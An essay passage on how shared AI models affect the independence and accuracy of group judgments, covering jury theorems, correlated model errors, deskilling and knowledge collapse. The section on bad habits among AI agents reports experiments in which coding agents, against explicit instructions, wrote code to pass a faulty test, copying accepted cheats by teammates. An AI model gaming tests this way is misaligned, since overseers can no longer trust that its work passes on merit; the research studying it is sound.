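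6. **Reveal the model's own recommendation.** It should come from a separate conversation in which the model saw the list of facts but not the members' opinions. Waiting until now prevents it from influencing the second judgments, and using a separate conversation keeps the facilitator from promoting its own answer.
7. **Combine the judgments by a rule chosen in advance.** If the committee chose the rule afterwards, members could pick whichever one gave the result they wanted.

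## Checking whether a group's opinions are still independent

Any rule for combining a committee's judgments treats each one as a separate opinion. If most members asked the same model before voting, the committee may have fewer independent opinions than members. The votes alone will not show this, because agreement looks the same whether members reached it separately or relied on the same source.

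### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a majority can be much more accurate than the people in it. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem. An odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each person has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and they make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

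If each person is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On an average question, about 40 of the 101 people will be wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 people are, which rarely happens when their mistakes are unrelated. If each person is right less than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

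People's mistakes must be independent on each particular question, and they may not be even if nobody consults anyone. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on two-thirds of cases, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a misleading symptom fools most of them. They are still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 will be right in only about 67% of cases.

### One model behind many votes

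Now the 101 people share a model that is right 90% of the time. On each question, each person adopts the model's answer with probability one half and otherwise uses their own judgment, which is still right 60% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75%.

When the model is right, each person is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the model is wrong, only the people who ignored it can be right, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the chance that at least 51 of 101 people are right is practically zero. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the model is, and it would be right about 90% of the time even in a group of a million. Each person is more accurate than before, but the group makes about five times as many mistakes.

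To find how much deference a group can afford, let d be the probability that a person adopts the model's answer and p the accuracy of their own judgment. When the model is wrong, each person is right with probability (1 − d)p. The crowd can be expected to overrule the model only if this exceeds one half, which means that

d < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit is one sixth for people who are right 60% of the time and three eighths for people who are right 80% of the time. The model's accuracy does not appear in the formula because the formula covers only cases where the model is wrong.

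The table shows how often a majority of 101 people is right at different levels of deference.

| Chance of adopting the model's answer | Majority right, with a 90% model | Majority right, with a 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| One sixth | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

A little deference improves the group's accuracy even with the weaker model, which is right 90% of the time. When deference reaches one sixth, the group has only an even chance of outvoting the model when it is wrong, so deferring to the weaker model already lowers the group's accuracy. Well above one sixth, the majority is only about as accurate as the model. With a model that is right 99% of the time, that is still better than the 98% the group would reach alone.

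Heavy deference also helps small groups, because they gain less accuracy from pooling independent opinions. If three people who are each right 60% of the time adopt the 90% model's answer half the time, the accuracy of their majority rises from 65% to 83%. With these accuracies, deferring half the time makes the majority less accurate only in groups of more than about 40 people, which is larger than a medicines committee but much smaller than a profession.

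### Opinion leaders

Long before language models existed, researchers studied this problem by imagining an opinion leader who does not vote but whose view each voter adopts with some probability. As Karge recounts, Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong assumed the leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann later allowed the leader to be more or less accurate, and identified the point at which the theorem's conclusion no longer holds.

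Karge and colleagues extended the result to questions with more than two answers. The limit on deference then depends on the voters' margin, m, which is how much more often they choose the right answer than the most popular wrong one. The guarantee holds as long as the probability of following the leader is below m/(1 + m). For yes/no questions and voters who are right 60% of the time, the margin is 0.2 and the limit is again one sixth. If there are five options, and people choose the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time, the margin is 0.25 and the limit is one fifth. The limit is slightly higher even though these people are right less often, because their wrong votes are divided among four answers.

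Karge also expresses the leader's influence as a correlation between votes, from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for identical ones. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation is the square of the probability of following. The limit of one sixth then corresponds to a correlation of 1/36, or about 0.03, so two voters could look almost independent even when their group is already past the limit.

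The same danger appears when people influence one another directly. According to the research that Hemmatian and colleagues review, connected groups reliably reach a consensus, but it tracks the truth only if influence is sufficiently dispersed. A shared model concentrates influence, and this is harder to see than a priest's influence over a village because committee members may not know that their colleagues asked the same chatbot.

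### Whether several models restore independence

One remedy is to use different models. Suppose the 101 people still defer half the time, but choose at random among three models, each of which is right 90% of the time. If the models make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, the same as without any model. If the models are always wrong on the same questions, the majority's accuracy stays at 90%.

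Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but one pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

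Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others of similar ability from other developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they may still serve a group well, but a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

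A second model can also be too lenient when it grades the first one's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and all nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model from Meta 67% of the time.

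Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If k voters have an average correlation of r between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas a majority of nine independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if the models were independent.

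Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But models also share errors where the answers are less open to interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would not know which one.

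In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) show mathematically that shared errors set a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot lower. In the example of the 101 people, this minimum is 10%. They used half the items in four benchmarks to estimate how 28 models' errors were related, then predicted how committees of models would do on the other half. The predictions that accounted for shared errors were much more accurate than those that assumed independence.

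Numerical estimates seem more promising, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Brenne and Meske tested this in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) by asking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for estimates such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway and a company's average share price in 2024. For each of eight tasks, they averaged 30 answers from each model separately and 30 answers drawn equally from all three.

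Brenne and Meske emphasise that averaging estimates consistently reduced error. But the error of the average can never be larger than the average error of the individual estimates, so this alone is weak evidence of a wise crowd. When Claude estimated one share price, averaging did not help. Its estimates were off by $41.63 on average and so was their mean, which happens only when all the estimates are too high or all are too low.

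A better test is whether mixing the models beat using just one of them. The mixed crowd had the lowest error on three of the eight tasks, twice by less than one percentage point. On the subway question it was off by 72%, compared with 41% for Claude, 126% for GPT-5 and 403% for Gemini. It had the highest error on only one task, where every average was within 1% of the truth. Mixing is therefore a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

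*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for smaller models, 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and 30 from a single model were typically worth little more than one.

### Questions without a right answer

Models may also resemble one another when they suggest ideas, which matters if many researchers ask them what to study. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. It compared numerical representations of the responses, scoring pairs higher when their meanings were closer. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor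 about time, most models compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. It found that 20–32% of answer pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

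It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers than models, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. The models in their newer sample compared time to a river in 80.5% of responses. Asking for an unusual metaphor made the most common idea less dominant, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

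### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that it can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker alone. In their main example, hiring, one firm may recognise a good candidate whom another has overlooked if they rank applicants separately, but if both use the same ranking, they overlook the same person. Each firm may still have good reason to adopt the algorithm, just as each of the 101 voters became more accurate by consulting the model.

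Using different models may not prevent this. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, all of them would have rejected about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, all 20 rejected about 20%. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, because accurate firms would also agree about unsuitable applicants. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who receive offers have more choice. However, a good applicant whom every model scores too low can still be rejected everywhere.

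### An experiment in which AI made errors more varied

AI help had the opposite effect in *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the first of two experiments, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital judged whether growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. An image-reading system, not a language model, helped some of them during a short training workshop, some while they judged the scans, and some during both. The researchers then simulated every possible three-person committee within each group and compared its majority vote with what independent errors would have produced.

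| When the AI helped | One trainee right | Majority of three right | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, pooling three opinions added less than three percentage points. With AI during diagnosis, it added about seven, and the committees came much closer to what independent trainees would have achieved. When a trainee without AI misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 trainees in the group had misjudged it too. With AI during diagnosis, the average was 26. Part of this drop is due to trainees making fewer errors overall. But 47 is about 1.8 times the number expected if errors were independent and all scans were equally hard, while 26 is about 1.3 times the corresponding number for trainees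 with AI.

In the second experiment, the effect persisted when trainees who had used the AI for 15 scans judged another 15 without it. Their simulated committees were right 93% of the time, compared with 82% for committees of trainees who had never used it, and their errors were again less alike. Trainees who had AI help only during training became more accurate individually, but their committees were slightly further from independence than those without AI, perhaps because everyone had learned from the same annotated examples.

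The most likely explanation is that the trainees did not defer blindly to the AI. The example of the 101 people assumes that they adopt the model's answer as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Trainees who had the AI only during diagnosis went against it 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. More than half were therefore right when the AI was wrong, so a majority vote could overrule it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who consulted the chatbot rejected only about 20% of its wrong answers, so a majority vote among them would nearly always have repeated its mistakes.

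He and colleagues point out that the scan stayed in front of the trainees, who had to interpret it themselves. The AI marked the growth, gave a probability and listed measurements, which gave them something to check. The researchers warned the trainees that the AI could be wrong and offered prizes for accuracy. A chatbot user often receives a finished answer and has less reason to look at anything else. The trainees were also beginners who shared many mistakes from the start, and the AI may have corrected those shared mistakes while leaving more individual ones. The evidence that the trainees could spot the AI's errors is limited, because the AI misread only five of the 30 scans.

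### A check that a group can run

A group can measure how its own members use a model if it has some past cases with known answers.

1. **Collect two sets of answers.** Members answer each case privately, consult the model as they normally would, and answer again. The group also records the model's answers. A model that is right 90% of the time will be wrong in only about 10 of 100 random cases, so the group should add more cases that the model gets wrong and analyse them separately.
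2. **Measure agreement on wrong answers.** For every pair of members who are both wrong, count how often they chose the same wrong answer, before and after. On yes/no questions, where wrong answers always match, count how often both members are wrong instead.
3. **Estimate how many independent opinions remain.** If two members are each wrong with probability e, and both wrong with probability b, the correlation between their errors is (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)). Average this over all pairs and put the result into Kohli's formula. Ten members with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent opinions. If consulting the model raises the correlation to 0.4, they are worth about two.
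4. **Look at the cases where the model was wrong.** Count how many members were right after consulting it. If fewer than half usually were, the majority will tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

The fourth step is the most important, because the correlation can look harmless. In the example of the 101 people, each person is wrong 25% of the time after consulting the model. Any two of them are both wrong on 8.5% of questions, compared with 6.25% if they were independent. The correlation is only 0.12, but it reduces 101 votes to the equivalent of about eight. Even that is an overestimate, because a majority of seven independent people who were each right 75% of the time would be right 93% of the time, while this crowd's majority is right 90% of the time. The fourth step makes the problem obvious, since only 30% of people are right when the model is wrong.

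If nobody knows the right answers, the group can count how often its members disagree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time should split, with at least two on each side, on about 61% of questions. A group that splits much less often may be relying on a common source, but it may also have had easy questions, so it should compare the answers its members gave before and after consulting the model.

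A group that fails the check can still use the model by counting its members' first answers and giving the model a separate vote. The hybrid confirmation tree similarly keeps human judgments separate from the AI's. A model that is right 90% of the time should count as much as 5.4 people who are each right 60% of the time, according to the weighting rule for independent votes. The combined vote of the 101 people and the model would then be right about 99% of the time, instead of 90%.

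## Keeping a community able to correct itself over time

Counting members' first answers separately protects a group only while its members can judge cases well on their own. If the pharmacist asks the model about every rash for five years, she may get worse at judging rashes, and her successors may never learn to judge them. Even if asking is sensible each time, her profession could gradually lose the ability to notice when the model is wrong.

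### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients examined with the AI switched off. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

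The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have changed. After the centres introduced AI, doctors with it switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, which suggests that something else did change. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI's marks and looked less carefully, which would be easier to reverse.

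In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. By contrast, in a study by He and colleagues, practising with AI helped committees of trainees judge later lung scans without it. Those trainees had to interpret every scan themselves, whereas the programmers could let the assistant write the code. AI seems more likely to weaken a skill when it does the work people would have learned that skill from.

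If a group relies on its members to catch a machine's mistakes, they still need the skills that the machine has mastered. If the machine hardly ever fails, people may not need those skills, just as few drivers need to handle a horse.

### Narrower research

AI may help individual scientists while making science as a whole less varied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

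Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the study does not show that AI tripled anyone's output. It also covers several decades, and for most of them "AI" meant tools such as image classifiers. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, looked for signs of language models in the wording of papers. Scientists who started using language models went on to post between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. They also cited more varied work, including more books and less-cited papers. Language models may therefore lead scientists to read more widely, even if AI narrows the range of topics they study.

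Messeri and Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that science could develop monocultures. Researchers may favour the questions and methods that suit AI, and AI may replace people with different backgrounds and standpoints. Scientists could then believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI can test. The microscope and other new instruments also drew researchers towards the questions they could help answer, but a language model can have this effect in every field at once.

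### Models that learn from models

Scientists who never use a chatbot still read text that language models helped write, and later models learn from such text. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models helped write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases by the end of that year.

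Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, use a die to explain how this can eliminate rare ideas. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose odds match the results. There is a 16% chance that no 2 came up, and a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers is missing. A missing number can never come back, however often the process repeats. Something similar happens to models trained repeatedly on their own output. However, Liapis and Panagopoulos report that developers can avoid it by adding the new text to the original human text instead of replacing the human text.

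Druck and Smith show that answers can also converge without retraining, when a model searches the web and finds its own writing. They had models answer questions from a set of web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, added these to the pages and repeated the process. In about 80% of 1,528 simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, it named the same people in every answer after five rounds. But when they ran the simulation again, it settled on different people, so the model's consistency was no evidence that its answer was right.

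Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, added no new human writing during the simulations. Two of their three designs also guaranteed that the model would find its own articles. Answers outside the simulations should therefore converge more slowly, if at all.

### Models of knowledge collapse

*Knowledge collapse* is the steady narrowing of the range of information available to people. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates people who choose between learning from the full range of knowledge and learning from an AI that mostly covers the middle of it. What they learn contributes to what the public believes. With a 20% discount on the AI, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. People can prevent this if they realise that rare knowledge is worth paying for, but they may not if they seldom see any.

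Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a more drastic result with an economic model. Applied to the pharmacist, it works as follows:

1. To treat a rash well, she needs general knowledge of how drugs cause rashes, and specific knowledge of this patient. The specific knowledge is worth nothing without the general knowledge.
2. When she works on a case, she learns about the patient and also adds slightly to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Her own contribution is so small that she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.
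3. An AI gives her specific knowledge about the patient. Her own work now gains her less, so she does less of it.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as new drugs and diseases appear. With less work on cases, the profession replaces less of what it loses.
5. Once there is less general knowledge, understanding a particular patient is worth less, so the next generation has even less reason to work.

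If X measures how precisely the profession knows the general facts, its value in the next period is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λE)),

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If Σ² is 0.1 and X starts at 1, ten periods without any effort reduce X to one half.

Whether knowledge can vanish completely depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. When general knowledge is already scarce, maintaining half as much takes only a quarter of the effort. If the elasticity is 2, people respond to this loss of knowledge by halving their effort, which is still more than enough to maintain what remains. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge drifts towards zero. The dividing line is 4, at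 which a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about a third.

Below that line, better AI reduces people's general knowledge, but the amount settles above zero. Above it, a profession whose general knowledge starts below a tipping point eventually loses all of it. If the AI is accurate enough, this happens no matter how much knowledge the profession starts with. On either side of the line, people gain from a modestly accurate AI, but eventually more accuracy makes them worse off.

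Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this elasticity. The best evidence that people cut their effort comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems, and add to general knowledge that way.

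The assumption in step 1 seems too strong. A patient who knows no pharmacology still benefits from being told the right dose. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although ChatGPT has solved open problems in geometric analysis. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let AI produce new general knowledge, and in that version some knowledge always survives. Human effort still matters there unless AI can replace it perfectly.

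Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation of the model are identical and that the generations never overlap. A real hospital has senior pharmacists who learned before AI arrived, and some people who enjoy working things out. They could preserve general knowledge for a while, but they eventually retire, so it also matters whether they teach anyone.

Research on Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from biology, suggests another way out. Copying others saves effort, so it spreads. But copiers don't notice when the world changes, and the population may end up doing no better than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI. Adding the AI didn't remove the paradox, but it disappeared when people relearned something for themselves after a copied answer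 failed. This works only if they can tell that the answer failed, which is easier with a broken program than with a wrong diagnosis.

### When sharing less helps

Communities can also lose good ideas by agreeing too quickly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman imagined scientists choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Using the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one, so if everyone gives up the new one, nobody will discover the mistake. Zollman found that scientists who see fewer of one another's results take longer to agree but are more often right.

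A simplified calculation (not Zollman's) shows why. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 60%. Five teams each try the new one on ten patients, and give it up if fewer than half of the patients they know about recover. If they share all their results, there is about a 6% chance that all five give it up. If each team sees only its own results, it has a 17% chance of giving it up, but the chance that all five do is about 1 in 8,000. Each team is more likely to be wrong at first, but at least one almost certainly keeps testing the new treatment and can convince the others later.

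This advantage depends on the evidence being weak. With 100 patients per team, teams that shared their results would drop the new treatment less than once in 100,000 times. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explored a wider range of cases in Zollman's model and found that less sharing helps only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, each collects little data, or the treatments hardly differ. Otherwise, sharing everything is faster and about as accurate.

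A shared model can act as a hub that links everyone. If all five teams ask the same model to summarise the research, they all see the same evidence even if they never speak to each other. If the summary leaves out the one promising trial, they all miss it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that when people get most of their knowledge through a few models, a few institutions gain power over which knowledge spreads.

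Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study such a hub mathematically. In their model, people repeatedly adjust their estimates towards those of their neighbours and of an AI, which learns from everyone's estimates. If the AI updates quickly, it mostly relearns what it has just taught people, and it can amplify the views of a group that already dominates. No way of weighting its training data will then reliably improve accuracy across different social networks. Slower updating makes reliable improvement possible, and separate AIs for particular topics or communities improve learning in every network they consider. However, people in the model receive evidence only once, at the start. A medical AI that also learns how patients fared could use those outcomes to correct its errors.

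### Reasons and dissent

Hila reaches a similar worry without mathematics. When a model is nearly always right, people gain little by looking up the reasons for its answers, so they get out of the habit. This seems harmless for any one person, but if enough people do it, not knowing the reasons becomes normal and fewer people can spot an error. The danger therefore grows as models improve. People have always accepted most things without knowing the reasons, as Hardwig pointed out, so the argument works best for the specialists everyone else relies on to know those reasons.

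Hila also considers the more hopeful possibility that if people stop producing reliable knowledge and models get worse as a result, people will have a new incentive to reason for themselves. In the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, scarce general knowledge instead makes learning less rewarding. Each may be right about different fields. A shortage of good programmers would raise their pay and attract others, but if nobody understood a disease any more, a student would have trouble starting to learn about it.

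In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) worries about the loss of disagreement, using José Medina's term "epistemic friction" for the productive tension between people with conflicting viewpoints. Someone whose experience doesn't fit the usual concepts may notice that those concepts leave something out. A human listener might be puzzled and ask for an explanation, whereas a model trained on the most common ways of speaking may give a fluent answer in familiar terms. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

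Ramsoomair considers the objection that better training could teach models to represent unusual voices. She replies that people would still talk to one another less, and so have fewer of the misunderstandings that make them question what they share. She also says that models don't stop to investigate misunderstandings, but current models can ask what a user means. A model can also raise objections on request, as the devil's advocate in Lee and colleagues' experiment did. It is less clear that a model could raise an objection that nobody has yet put into words.

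### Bad habits among AI agents

AI agents in a community can pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Only 7% of agents working alone did so. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the code, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

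These figures are for one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. With other models, rejecting cheats was not enough to prevent more cheating, since even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

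Warnings worked better. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others did too. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents that picked up bad behaviour in real incidents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent saw. But the experiments are artificial, since honest agents could never pass the test and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

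"Habit" may also be too strong a word. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%). But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The behaviour seems to depend mostly on what the agent can see at the time, so a team may be able to stop it by cleaning up the shared record. It could last longer if developers trained new models on accepted work that contained cheats.

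### What a community can do

Most of the proposed remedies make a community slower or less accurate now in return for better judgment later.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing some work without AI | Slower or less accurate work in those cases | It is unclear how much is enough |
| Protecting dissent | Some people pursue ideas that turn out to be wrong | Simulations of scientists, and Vaid's experiments on AI agents |
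| Using varied models | Each model may be less accurate at first | Experiments with small language models |
| Recording provenance | Time spent on labelling, and incomplete records | Mostly indirect, from training experiments |
| Limiting AI's accuracy | Worse advice for everyone now | A mathematical model |

The Polish doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, yet they found fewer adenomas in those examinations. If the drop was real, occasional practice may not be enough. Hospitals would also struggle to tell whether such practice was working, because each would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the economic model, suggests that professions with mandatory training are safer, because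 their members cannot cut their learning as sharply.

Protecting dissent has limits as well. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial opinions can have the same benefit as limited sharing, because stubborn scientists keep testing an idea after others would have given up. But stubborn scientists who also share little may keep disagreeing for too long. Dissenters also need some power. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of agents in another AI research group objected to cheating but could not stop it. In a hospital, giving dissenters power might mean letting anyone who questions a recommendation have it withheld until someone has answered.

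In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the same training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly trained each group on text its own members had written. A single model predicted human text best at first, because it had learned from all the data. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and the advantage of variety grew with somewhat larger models, though even these were thousands of times smaller than current ones. The models had also learned from different text, so buying three chatbots trained on much the same text may not help.

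Provenance records show whether a person or a model wrote something and what it was based on. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for tracking provenance, along with "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own abilities. Provenance records would help developers keep enough human writing in their training data, and would help readers notice when five articles that agree all came from one model's answer. But people who expect others to think less of AI-assisted work have a reason not to label it.

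Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model also supports limiting AI's accuracy. If general knowledge has fallen too far, the policy would first temporarily ban AI that gives personal recommendations, then permanently limit its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible. It would also be hard to defend to a patient whose doctor had to use the less accurate system, especially while nobody knows whether effort is elastic enough to justify the policy.

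Kallel and El Louadi prefer to improve how people pool knowledge that others have checked. In the economic model, this always makes people better off, which seems to conflict with Zollman's result. But people in the economic model never have to choose between rival treatments, whereas Zollman's scientists stop learning about any treatment they give up. A group of hospitals could therefore publish all their results and still pay one team to keep testing a treatment that the others have dropped.

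## Deciding who answers for the result and who gets credit

If the treatment that one team kept testing works, the team will want the credit, but if it harms patients, somebody will have to explain why the team continued. A paper's authors usually get the credit and answer for the result. But when a model has done much of the work, an author may not have had the main idea and may be unable to explain it. Mathematics is the clearest case, because computers can now determine whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to decide who deserves credit for it and who should answer questions about it.

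### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if they do, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. There was no paper, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

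*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation in number theory. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

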